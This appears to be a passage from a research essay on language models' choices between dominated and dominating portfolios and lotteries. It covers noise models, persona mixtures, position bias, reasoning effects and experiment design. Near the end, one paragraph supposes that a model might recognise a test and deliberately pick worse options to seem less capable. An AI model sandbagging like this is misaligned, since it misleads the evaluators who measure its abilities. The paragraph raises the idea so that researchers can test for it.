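A portfolio with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 dominates one with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 25. R is 500 for the first and 706 for the second. Llama 3.1 8B has a κ of 0.0386 and a β of 0.0091, so its log-odds of choosing the first are 0.0386 × (1 + 0.0091 × 206), or about 0.11. It would therefore pick the dominated portfolio 47% of the time. Gemma 4 31B has a much larger κ, which gives log-odds of about 2.85 and a rate of 5.5%.

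The table shows the same calculation for all seven open-weight models. The close pair is the one above. The wide pair comes from opposite corners of the experiment's grid, where one has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 55. The rates are calculated from Buchanan and Foster's estimates, not measured.

| Model | κ | β | Predicted rate, close pair | Predicted rate, wide pair |
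|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 47% | 18% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 42% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 42% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 34% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 38% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 26% | below 0.001% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 5.5% | below 0.001% |

All seven models have a perfect monotonicity score of 1.000, including the one that would take the far worse portfolio 18% of the time. For the five closed models, the predicted rate on the close pair ranges from about 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to about 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

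The main weakness of these predictions is that Buchanan and Foster left dominance pairs out of the menus they used to estimate κ and β. Applying the estimates to dominance pairs assumes that κ is the same there, which is true under the additive-noise account but not under its rivals. The table therefore shows the rates we would expect if the noise scale were constant, and the true rates could be much lower.

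The predictions also depend on which trade-offs the researchers use and how they word the prompt. Buchanan and Foster chose menus with large differences between the portfolios because these give the most precise estimates. When they drew menus at random from the same grid, the share of variation that the formula explained for Gemma 4 31B fell from 98% to 69%, and κ rose to 2.03. With the new estimates, the predicted rate for Gemma on the close pair falls from 5.5% to 1.8%, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B stays at 47%. Replacing the original prompt with a terse list of figures raises the predicted rate for Llama on the wide pair from 18% to 42%.

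Position bias also affects the rate, but the formula describes the log-odds after Buchanan and Foster have removed it. Qwen3 14B favours the label "A" by about 1.4 units of log-odds on average. On the close pair, where the formula predicts a gap of only about 1.1, the model would choose the dominated portfolio 8% of the time when the better one is A and 58% of the time when the better one is B. The average is 33%, compared with 26% without the bias, and "A" would be the model's top answer in both orders. Yet "A" was never its top answer in both orders on any of the 180 dominance pairs in Buchanan and Foster's position test. Either few of those pairs were this close, or the model's gap on dominance pairs is larger than the formula predicts.

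### Why the average gap is misleading

Buchanan and Foster also report the average size of the gaps, ignoring sign, across the seven open-weight models. They give separate averages for dominance pairs, trade-offs between risk and return, and pairs they designed to have equal utility. The last two columns convert each average into a rate and a sample size.

| Type of pair | Average log-odds | Rate for the less likely option | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
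|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 6.1 | 0.2% | about 1,340 |
| Trade-off | 4.2 | 1.5% | about 200 |
| Equal utility | 1.8 | 14% | about 20 |

To get the sample size, let p be the rate. The chance of seeing no such choice in n independent samples is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

These models could choose dominated portfolios much more often than 0.2% of the time, because a large average gap can include models with small gaps. Suppose one model has a gap of 0.2 and another a gap of 12. Their average gap is 6.1, but the first picks the dominated portfolio 45% of the time and the second almost never, so the average rate is about 22%. Once a gap is large, making it larger barely changes the rate, so a model with a very large gap can raise the average gap a lot without offsetting the mistakes of a model with a small one.

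The fitted parameters suggest that averaging the gaps before converting them to a rate understates the rate of dominated choices. If dominance pairs were spread evenly over the grid, the better portfolio's mean would be 6 points higher on average and its R about 1,070 lower. The predicted average gap would then be 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 16 for Gemma 4 31B, with an average of 4.7 across the seven models. A gap of 4.7 corresponds to a rate of 0.9%, but converting each model's gap to a rate and then averaging the rates gives about 10%. Averaging gaps within a model also understates its rate, because its close pairs produce most of its dominated choices.

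The number of samples needed to observe a dominated choice also varies greatly. If the prediction is right, five samples from Llama 3.1 8B on the close pair would have a 95% chance of including one. Researchers who want to observe dominated choices should therefore start with close pairs and models with a low κ.

### What the softmax formula leaves open

A supporter of additive noise might say that no further test is needed, because softmax sampling gives every label some probability and is equivalent to adding a random error to each logit. The case is even stronger for a one-token answer. The network computes the same logits for the same prompt each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. The only random event is the selection of the token, so no character is drawn beforehand who could then follow a ranking without error.

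Some researchers treat variation in a model's repeated answers as noise. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for various features by fitting one set of utility weights to each model. Economists often use a mixed logit, which lets the weights vary between choosers, but the paper rejects it on the grounds that one model's variation is sampling noise and not a difference in preferences. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) similarly describes variation between runs as noise around a single fixed judgment.

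Neither study tests that interpretation against a mixture. The first assumes it when choosing a statistical model. In the second, repeated answers hardly varied even as the temperature rose from 0 to 2, so there was little variation to explain.

A more basic problem with the argument from softmax is that any split between two answers fits the formula. If a model picks A with probability p, a logit gap of ln[p/(1 − p)] reproduces that probability exactly. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) points out that researchers can write any distribution over a finite set of outcomes as a choice with Gumbel errors, and that data alone can't distinguish this mechanism from another with the same probabilities. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, similarly warned that researchers can use the logit form, or misuse it, without any theory of choice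 behind it.

A mixture of characters could produce the split. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explain why a model trained only to predict text should behave like such a mixture. The training text rarely shows what kind of person wrote it, so the model predicts best by averaging over the possible writers, giving more weight to those who fit the context.

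So the probabilities of a one-token answer can match those of random preference even if the model doesn't literally draw a character. The two accounts differ in how the logit gaps on different menus relate to each other. Additive noise with a constant scale requires each gap to be the difference between two fixed utilities. The earlier chooser with a random taste for risk took a sure $40 over the $100 ticket 60% of the time and over the $90 ticket 76% of the time. A softmax model can match those shares with gaps of about 0.4 and 1.2, and fixed utilities would then make the gap between the two tickets about 0.75. But the softmax model can also have a gap of 10 between the tickets, because the network computes new logits for each prompt and the formula doesn't require the three gaps to be consistent.

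Real models do produce gaps that don't agree in this way. The seven models that Chawla and colleagues tested all choose tokens through a softmax, yet nearly all of the results contradicted additive noise. For instance, when OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had to say who should be sacrificed in a car accident, it tended to favour sacrificing a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues say their mixture of rankings describes the choices only "as if" the model had several rankings, and doesn't describe its internal mechanism.

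The case for a mixture is weaker for chatbots than for models that have only learned to predict text. Kang and colleagues argue that later training to follow instructions gives a model one consistent voice, so it no longer behaves like a simple average over people. They compared seven models before and after such training. Before it, human dialogue was about as predictable to the models as their own output. Afterwards, their own output was very predictable to them and human dialogue much less so. This evidence concerns conversation rather than choices between options, but all the models that Buchanan and Foster tested had this kind of training. Running the same dominance pairs on both versions of an open-weight model would show whether the training changes how the gaps relate to one another.

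### Comparing pairs with equal predicted gaps

Testing between the accounts requires several menus. The researcher first fits a utility function to a model's choices on trade-offs alone, then uses it to predict the utility gap in each dominance pair. The researcher then matches each dominance pair with a trade-off that has the same predicted gap and compares how often the model picks the less favoured option in each.

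The estimates for Gemma 4 31B provide an example. In both pairs below, the favoured portfolio has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Alternative | Type of pair | Predicted log-odds | Rate under additive noise | When would a character choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 9, standard deviation 25 | Dominance | 2.85 | 5.5% | β below −0.0049 |
| Mean 12, standard deviation 35 | Trade-off | 2.79 | 5.8% | β below 0.0023 |

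Under additive noise with a constant scale, the model should choose the two alternatives about equally often. Under random preference, if each character has its own β, about 6% of characters could well be risk-tolerant enough to accept a standard deviation of 35 for two extra points of return, which would produce the trade-off rate. But even a risk-neutral character prefers a mean of 10 to a mean of 9, so a character would have to like risk a great deal to choose the dominated portfolio, and the dominated-choice rate should be far lower.

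For an open-weight model, this comparison takes only four passes through the network, one for each pair in each order. A position-corrected gap of about 2.85 on the dominance pair, as predicted, would support constant-scale noise. A gap of 8 would mean a rate of 0.03%, and many such results would be strong evidence against constant-scale noise. With a closed model, about 54 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one dominated choice if the true rate is 5.5%. Each model needs its own matched pairs, because a model with a different β won't have equal predicted gaps on these two pairs.

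First-order dominated lotteries would make a cleaner test than portfolios, because a taste for risk can't explain choosing them.

The equal-gap test is only as reliable as the fitted utility function. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a wide range of utility functions to six models' choices between lotteries and tested them on held-out lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 60% of those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model based on Llama 8B. They warn against interpreting a fitted utility function before checking how well it predicts choices. For the equal-gap test, the predicted probabilities matter more than the percentage of correct predictions, because even a perfect model of a chooser who splits 60/40 would predict only 60% of its choices correctly.

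Buchanan and Foster's averages allow a rough version of the test. If dominance pairs are spread evenly over the grid, their main estimates predict an average gap of 4.7, and the estimates from randomly drawn trade-offs predict 6.4. The actual average on dominance pairs was 6.1. This shows no sign that models give dominating portfolios a large extra advantage, which mildly favors additive noise. If the tested pairs were further apart than an even spread, the predictions would be higher and leave even less room for such an advantage. However, Gemma 4 31B accounts for about half of the total in both predictions, so the averages could hide a large advantage in a weaker model. Individual pairs would also still need to be checked.

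Finding far fewer dominated choices than the fitted utilities predict wouldn't establish random preference either, because dominance may simply make the better option easier to recognise. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), each option has a fixed value, but the chooser receives only a noisy signal about which is better. The probability of choosing the better option is

$$P = \Phi(\sqrt{\tau_{xy}}),$$

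where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ<sub>xy</sub> is the precision of the signal for that pair, not a temperature. Precision is higher when the options are similar feature by feature, and also when one dominates the other. A precision of 2.5 gives an error rate of 5.7%, while a precision of 9 gives 0.13%. Two pairs with the same difference in value could therefore have very different error rates, even though the chooser's preferences never change.

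### Temperature and one-token answers

Lowering the temperature doesn't separate noise from preference in one-token answers, because it scales the whole logit gap, whatever produced it. A 70/30 split at temperature 1 becomes about 84/16 at temperature 0.5, whether the split reflects a small difference in utility or the network has averaged over characters, 70% of whom would choose the first option.

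The change from 70/30 to 84/16 at a lower temperature is no evidence against a mixture. Lowering the temperature would leave the split at 70/30 if the system drew a character before each answer and each character was almost certain of its choice. But in a one-token answer, the network combines the characters into a single logit gap before temperature has any effect. Temperature can't identify lapses either, because a rate caused by a tendency to answer carelessly would shrink in the same way.

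The results in Foster (2026), *Do Language Models Mix?*, are consistent with this. Foster had models play a game in which one player wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ. Higher temperatures pushed the choices on each prompt towards an even split, which the formula predicts whatever the source of the split.

Raising the temperature can still make dominated choices easier to measure. At temperature 2, a gap of 6.1 gives a dominated-choice rate of 4.5%, so about 65 samples have a 95% chance of including one, compared with about 1,340 at temperature 1. The researcher can then calculate the original gap from the rate. The interface has to allow a temperature this high, and the researcher has to count answers other than A and B separately, because a higher temperature makes those more likely too.

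### Drawing a preference while reasoning

A model can draw a preference at random if it writes out its reasoning before choosing. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early random choice can affect everything that follows. Suppose that in 60% of samples a model begins by saying that protecting its capital matters most, and in the other 40% that a higher return is worth some risk. If it then reasons consistently with that opening, its final choices split 60/40, even though the last token is almost certain in every sample. Every token satisfies the additive-noise formula, but the choices follow random preference. On a dominance pair, both openings would lead to the dominant option.

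Some evidence suggests that early tokens can have such lasting effects. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that starting a model's reasoning with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led it to check and revise its work, which made its answers longer and improved its results in mathematics. However, checking one's work is different from having a taste for risk, and more checking should reduce dominated choices whatever the model's preferences.

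The draw might also come later. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action an agent favoured as it reasoned. The agents typically committed to an action around the middle of their reasoning, after switching 6 times on average. Before that point, 68% of the sentences interpreted the situation, so many of the switches probably came from working out the facts rather than from changing preferences.

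A model may sometimes decide before it reasons. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a software tool. The classifier was sometimes accurate before the model had produced any reasoning tokens. Altering that activity changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. If choices between lotteries work the same way, the reasoning would mostly explain a choice that the prompt had already determined. It isn't clear how common this is. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) failed to reproduce a similar finding about early answers to multiple-choice questions, although it tested only one small model and one of its control checks failed.

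Reasoning often reduces variation. In Foster's game, in the role and at the stakes where one action had the largest prize, Gemma 4 31B reasoned first and chose the same action in all 40 replies on 65 of 72 versions of the prompt. When the stakes gave it no reason to prefer either action, it chose the first one listed in all 1,440 replies. If the replies were averaged over both orders of the actions, this rule would look like an even split between two kinds of character, so anyone looking for a mixture should first examine each order separately.

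Buchanan and Foster briefly tested four models with written reasoning. κ rose in all four, and in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.039 to 0.182. That would lower the model's predicted rate on the wide pair from 18% to 0.5% if position had no effect. But its bias towards "A" also grew, from 0.17 to 2.6 units of log-odds, which would raise the predicted rate, averaged over both orders, to about 3%.

With an open-weight model, researchers could find where the variation comes from by sampling many reasoning texts and reading the final logits after each one. If the final probabilities are all close to the overall choice share, most of the variation comes from the last token. If they are close to 0% after some texts and 100% after others, most of it comes from the reasoning. In that case, random preference predicts that nearly every text leads to the better option on a dominance pair. When a text leads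 to the dominated option, researchers can read it to see whether the model made an arithmetic mistake, misread the menu or expressed a preference for less.

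## When a dominated choice is not a sign of noise

A language model can choose a dominated option for reasons other than lapses or random errors in its valuations. It might favour whichever answer comes first, for example, or follow an instruction to lose. Researchers can check for most of these causes by changing the menu or the prompt and seeing whether the dominated-choice rate changes.

### A preference for one label

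When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolio under both labels, Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, with an average of 58% for the label it favoured. The figure was 87% for Llama 3.1 70B and above 95% for nine of the twelve models.

This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it also affects choices between different ones. On pairs designed to have equal utility, the seven open-weight models chose the same label in both orders 42% of the time, compared with 14% on trade-offs and 0% on dominance pairs. These figures come from exact logits, so they contain no sampling noise. Sampled answers would be harder to interpret, because a model that answered at random would also choose the same label in both orders half the time.

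The 0% means the preference for the better portfolio always outweighed the bias, but the bias can still add dominated choices to a set of sampled answers. Suppose a model picks the $90 ticket 0.1% of the time when the $100 ticket is option A, and 6% of the time when it is option B. Pooling equal numbers of answers from the two orders gives a dominated-choice rate of about 3%, which looks like ordinary noise.

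Swapping the order of the tickets separates the model's preference for the $100 ticket from its bias towards "A". The log-odds of A over B are 6.91 in the first order and −2.75 in the second. Half the difference, 4.83, measures the preference, and half the sum, 2.08, measures the bias. Without the bias, the model would pick the $90 ticket only 0.8% of the time.

The log-odds correction needs a good estimate for each order. If a closed model never picks the $90 ticket in one order, the log-odds for that order are undefined. A simpler check is to count the dominated choices in each order. At a rate of 3%, 200 samples split evenly between the orders should contain about six dominated choices. If all six came from the same order, bias would be the likely cause, because unbiased noise would give such a lopsided result only about one time in 32.

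The bias varies between menus, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Qwen3 14B favoured "A" by an average of 1.4 units of log-odds on the main trade-offs, but its scores on identical portfolios imply an average bias of more than 7 units. Qwen3 8B favoured "A" by 0.3 units on the main trade-offs and "B" by about 1 unit on randomly drawn ones. Researchers therefore need a swapped version of each menu.

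In Buchanan and Foster's prompts, "A" always comes first, so the swap removes the effects of letter and position together. Other designs have to vary them separately. In his matching game, Foster used three pairs of letters, both assignments of letters to actions and both listing orders, for twelve versions of each prompt. When answering immediately, Qwen3.8 27B chose an action 29 percentage points less often when the action was labeled J than when it was labeled F. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 points more often under Z than under W.

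Current models also use position to break ties. When the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer either action, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each reasoned and then chose the first one listed in at least 348 of 360 replies. This habit could be mistaken for lapses. If a model overlooked the difference between the $90 and $100 tickets 6% of the time, and took the first ticket whenever it did, it would choose the dominated ticket in 6% of answers when that ticket came first and never when it came second. The pooled rate would be 3%, the same as if the model had lapsed 6% of the time.

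Training can remove much of the bias. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly risk-neutral, they also penalized it for treating identical portfolios differently and for changing its preference when the order changed. The resulting model's average bias was indistinguishable from zero.

### Reasoning can enlarge the bias

Written reasoning increased the average label bias in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested with it, including Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the bias in log-odds, with positive numbers indicating a bias towards "A". The last two columns divide the bias by κ to give the change in expected return, in percentage points, that would have the same effect on the choice if R stayed fixed.

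| Model | Bias, immediate answer | Bias, after reasoning | In points of return, immediate | In points of return, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The bias grew faster than κ in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the label "A" came to count for as much as 14 points of expected return, though returns on the grid range only from 2% to 18%. The change of direction in Qwen3 8B is less surprising because the direction of its bias already varied between sets of menus.

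Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias, or may make the choice depend in a new way on the path the reasoning takes. For instance, a text that begins with the merits of option A might go on to recommend it.

These results don't imply that all reasoning makes order matter more. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, order had almost no effect on models trained for mathematical reasoning. It also had little effect on the 360 people who faced the same choices, though more than on those models. Reasoning may also improve other kinds of consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues, who found that violations of the axioms of expected utility were widespread in language models but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. A model's choices could therefore become more coherent on average while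 its position bias grew.

### A lower mean and a wider spread

A model might also pick a mean-risk dominated portfolio because it prefers it. In the earlier pair, one portfolio returns −2% or 18% and the other −13% or 27%, with equal chances. Suppose the investor starts with $100.

| Portfolio | Final wealth, equal chances | Average | Standard deviation | Average of squared wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
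| First | $98 or $118 | $108 | $10 | 11,764 |
| Second | $87 or $127 | $107 | $20 | 11,849 |

An investor whose utility is the square of final wealth will choose the second portfolio, even though this utility always rises with wealth. A character with this utility would therefore choose the dominated portfolio without making a mistake.

An investor doesn't need a taste for risk to prefer the dominated portfolio, because a mean and a standard deviation don't fully describe a portfolio. Suppose the first portfolio instead has a 99% chance of leaving the investor with $109 and a 1% chance of leaving $8. Its average is still about $108 and its standard deviation about $10. A risk-averse investor with CRRA utility and r = 2 would value it the same as a sure $97 and the second portfolio the same as a sure $103. Buchanan and Foster's prompts don't rule out such a distribution, so a risk-averse model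 that assumed a small chance of a large loss could reasonably choose the dominated portfolio.

Such differences in taste do not affect first-order dominance. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) defines it as a ranking shared by all utility functions that never fall as money rises.

This agreement holds only under first-order dominance. If A doesn't dominate B and the two lotteries differ, there is some sum that B has a better chance of exceeding. Someone who needs more than that sum to pay off a debt may care about little else and choose B, while still valuing every extra dollar slightly. In the table, the debt could be $120, which only the second portfolio can cover. So unless researchers make further assumptions about the characters' tastes, first-order dominance pairs are the only ones on which a set of monotone characters must choose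 B at a rate of exactly zero. Researchers can check for first-order dominance by giving every prize and probability in the prompt and comparing the cumulative probabilities.

### Dominance that is hard to see

People often choose a first-order dominated lottery when the description hides the dominance. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, offered people two lotteries whose payoffs depended on the colour of a randomly drawn marble.

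| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of marbles | 90% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Worse lottery | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| Better lottery | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

All 88 people who saw this version chose the better lottery, which pays at least as much for every colour. Tversky and Kahneman then merged colours that had the same payoff. The worse lottery now had a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. The better one had a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. Of the 124 people who saw the merged version, 58% chose the worse lottery, even though one in ten participants would play their choices for real money.

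Merging the colours didn't change either lottery's chances of any payoff, but it left the worse lottery with two winning colours and one losing colour, and the better one with one winning colour and two losing ones. If each lottery had a fixed utility and the noise stayed the same, people would have chosen the worse one equally often in both versions.

The 58% isn't significantly above half, as Birnbaum and Navarrete point out, so guessing alone could explain the result of the second version. In their own experiment, a clear majority chose the worse gamble. They gave 100 students four pairs of gambles, mixed in with many other choices. In one pair, the better gamble had a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The worse one had a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. Of the 100 students, 73 chose the worse gamble in this pair, and 61, 73 and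 73 did in the other three, an average of 70%. In twelve pairs where the dominance was obvious, the students chose the worse gamble only 4% of the time.

A preference for one side can't explain the 70%. Birnbaum and Navarrete put the better gamble on the left in two pairs and on the right in the other two, so someone who always chose the same side would have picked the worse gamble half the time.

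They had predicted the result from a theory in which people value a gamble as a weighted average of its prizes. A prize's weight rises less than proportionally with its probability, so splitting an outcome into two similar ones increases their combined weight. In the example, the better gamble splits the low outcome into $12 and $14, while the worse one splits the high outcome into $90 and $96. With estimates from an earlier study, the theory gives values of $56.99 for the better gamble and $63.23 for the worse one.

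Results like these count against all three accounts in their simple forms. Neither lapses nor random preference over monotone orderings can produce a majority for the worse gamble. Additive noise can't either, if the fixed utilities respect dominance and the errors have the same distribution for both options. Noise around a utility that ranks the worse gamble higher could lead people to choose it 70% of the time, but the main cause would then be how people value gambles, not the noise.

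The students also differed from one another. Forty-one chose the worse gamble in all four pairs and nine never did. If every student had chosen it with the same 70% probability each time, about 24 would have chosen it in all four pairs and about one in none. A language model that imitated a random student each time would therefore sometimes imitate one who usually makes this mistake and sometimes one who usually avoids it, even though nearly all the students want more money.

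Buchanan and Foster's portfolios can't reveal whether language models make the same mistake, because a mean and a standard deviation contain no separate outcomes to divide or merge. A direct test would present Birnbaum and Navarrete's pair in its original form and in a form that makes the dominance obvious:

| Probability | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12 | $12 |
| 5% | $14 | $12 |
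| 5% | $96 | $90 |
| 85% | $96 | $96 |

The gambles differ in expected value by only 40 cents. At the earlier noise scale of $1.44, a risk-neutral chooser picks the $90 ticket 3% of the time. Additive noise at that scale would produce a dominated-choice rate of 43% in both forms. Lapses would produce the same low rate in both, and monotone characters who make no mistakes would never choose the dominated gamble in either. If the model had learned the human mistake, the rate should be high in the original form and low in the obvious one. A model that correctly calculated expected values would choose the better gamble in both.

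*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* provides evidence that the form of a question can systematically change a language model's preferences. Across 25,920 calls, the four models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tended to choose the safer of two gambles but to put a higher price on the riskier one when asked for prices in a separate session.

In some experiments, the model has to learn the payoffs by trying the options, so the dominance isn't apparent at first. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) includes a task in which one option pays 8 whenever the other pays 6, and both otherwise pay nothing. Choosing the worse option in the early rounds may be a sensible way to gather information. The paper reports that both people and models chose the better option more often in this task than in one where the two payoffs tended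 to move in opposite directions. To separate exploration from error, researchers can state the payoffs in the prompt or analyze only the later rounds.

### Two reasonable choices that combine badly

Dominance can also be hidden across two decisions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make both of these choices:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

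In the first choice, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases. Yet 73% of people chose the dominated combination, and only 3% chose the one that dominates it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined figures, everyone chose the better combination.

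Neither of the popular choices is dominated on its own, and someone who prefers more money could make either. The dominated combination results from evaluating them separately. According to *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026), respecting dominance means that the way decisions are divided up cannot affect the choice.

A language model that makes the two choices in separate conversations can't combine them, so a dominated combination wouldn't be evidence of noise or of an unusual preference. If the model chose the same combination when it saw both decisions together, researchers could present the combined figures as a single menu. Only the choice from that menu would fairly test random utility against random preference.

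### Answers outside the menu

Some dominated choices may come from how researchers record answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, half for each order of the two tickets. It picks the better ticket 960 times and the dominated one 5 times, and gives no usable answer 35 times. Without the unusable replies, the dominated-choice rate is 0.5%. If the software recorded all the unusable replies as "B", about half would count as choices of the dominated ticket, and the rate would rise to about 2.2%. The extra choices would look like lapses because they wouldn't depend on the prizes.

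A reply can also begin with a label that isn't the model's choice. A program that read only the first word would record "A higher prize is better, so I choose B" as a choice of A. Buchanan and Foster count any token that reads as "a" or "A" after removing surrounding spaces. This is reasonable after the words "I choose Option", but it would be risky in a free-form answer. A model may also put an asterisk before the letter to make it bold, in which case the first token is not a label.

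Researchers should therefore report unusable answers separately and read a sample of the replies recorded as dominated choices. In the example, the true rate could range from 0.5% to 4%, depending on what the model would have chosen in the 35 unusable cases.

### Choosing the worse option on purpose

A prompt may give the model a reason to choose the dominated option, for example by asking it to play a foolish investor or by describing a game in which the lowest score wins. A dominated choice then shows that the model followed the prompt. Without such an instruction, the model might still adopt a character that prefers less money, or misread the prizes as prices and pick the cheaper ticket.

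Repeating the choice with losses helps distinguish these possibilities. In the table, each ticket has a 50% chance of winning or losing the stated amount.

| What drives the choice | Win $90 or win $100 | Lose $90 or lose $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for more money | Win $100 | Lose $90 |
| Preference for less money | Win $90 | Lose $100 |
| Choice of the smaller number | Win $90 | Lose $90 |

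A model may also care about something besides its own winnings. If it assumes that the researcher pays the prize, it might choose the $90 ticket to save the researcher money. The ticket is then worse in one respect and better in another, so it isn't dominated from the model's point of view. Stating where the money comes from, or having the model choose for a client who wants as much money as possible, would remove this motive.

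A model might also choose a dominated option if it recognised the question as a test and had some reason to appear less capable. In that case, it should choose dominated options less often when the same choice appears within an ordinary task. Asking the model to explain its choice may help, but an explanation written afterwards may not give the real reason.

An instruction to randomise can produce dominated choices too. Foster told models to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time. If the letters had stood for the two tickets, a model told to pick the $90 ticket 10% of the time would have had to make dominated choices to follow the instruction. The actual rate might have been far from 10%, because none of the models reliably matched the stated probabilities without a random number generator.

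## What happens when a dominated third option is added

The tests so far offer the model a dominated option and a single better one. Researchers can also add a dominated option to a pair in which neither option dominates the other. They can measure how often the model picks the dominated option and whether adding it changes the choice between the other two.

Suppose a model chooses between a sure $40 (option a) and a ticket with a 50% chance of $100 (option b), and it picks option a 60% of the time and option b 40% of the time. Option c is a ticket with a 50% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing, so both a and b dominate it.

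In the logit form of additive noise, the odds of a to b depend only on the gap between their fixed utilities, so adding c leaves the odds at 1.5. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If c gets 2%, a falls from 60% to 58.8% and b falls from 40% to 39.2%. Under random preference with monotone orderings, c never ranks first, and adding it doesn't change how any ordering ranks a against b, so the shares stay at 60% and 40%.

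| Account | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise, logit form | 58.8% | 39.2% | 2% |
| Random preference | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Random preference with 6% lapses | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| Additive noise after discarding dominated options | 60% | 40% | 0% |

So c's share can distinguish the two simple accounts but not the mixed ones. As with pairs, making c worse would help tell additive noise from lapses. Under additive noise, c's share is also linked to choices from pairs, so a model that picks c 2% of the time here should pick it 3.3% of the time against a alone and 4.9% against b alone.

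A large change in the odds of a to b would count against both accounts, because in both, adding c changes neither the fixed utilities nor the distribution of orderings. If the errors follow another distribution, the odds can move slightly, but c's 2% must come from the shares of a and b, so the odds must stay between 1.45 and 1.58. A persona mixture allows a larger change, because its mix of characters may change with the prompt, but no monotone character would pick c.

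### How far the odds move

Buchanan and Foster ran this test on their twelve models. They measured the log-odds between two portfolios, added a portfolio c that both of them mean-risk dominate, and measured the log-odds again, correcting for position each time. If D is the change in the log-odds, their index of unchanged odds is

$$I = \frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}.$$

An index of 1 means that adding c changed nothing. The model averages range from 0.122 to 0.920. For a single comparison, 0.122 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds, or roughly a fifteenfold change in the odds, which would turn a 60/40 split into about 96/4 or 9/91, depending on the direction of the shift. The table converts each model's average index the same way. Because the index flattens out for large shifts, a model's true average shift is at least as large as the one shown. The last column divides the shift shown by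 κ to express it in points of expected return, as with the label bias earlier.

| Model | Index of unchanged odds | Equivalent shift in log-odds | In points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.498 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.503 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
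| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

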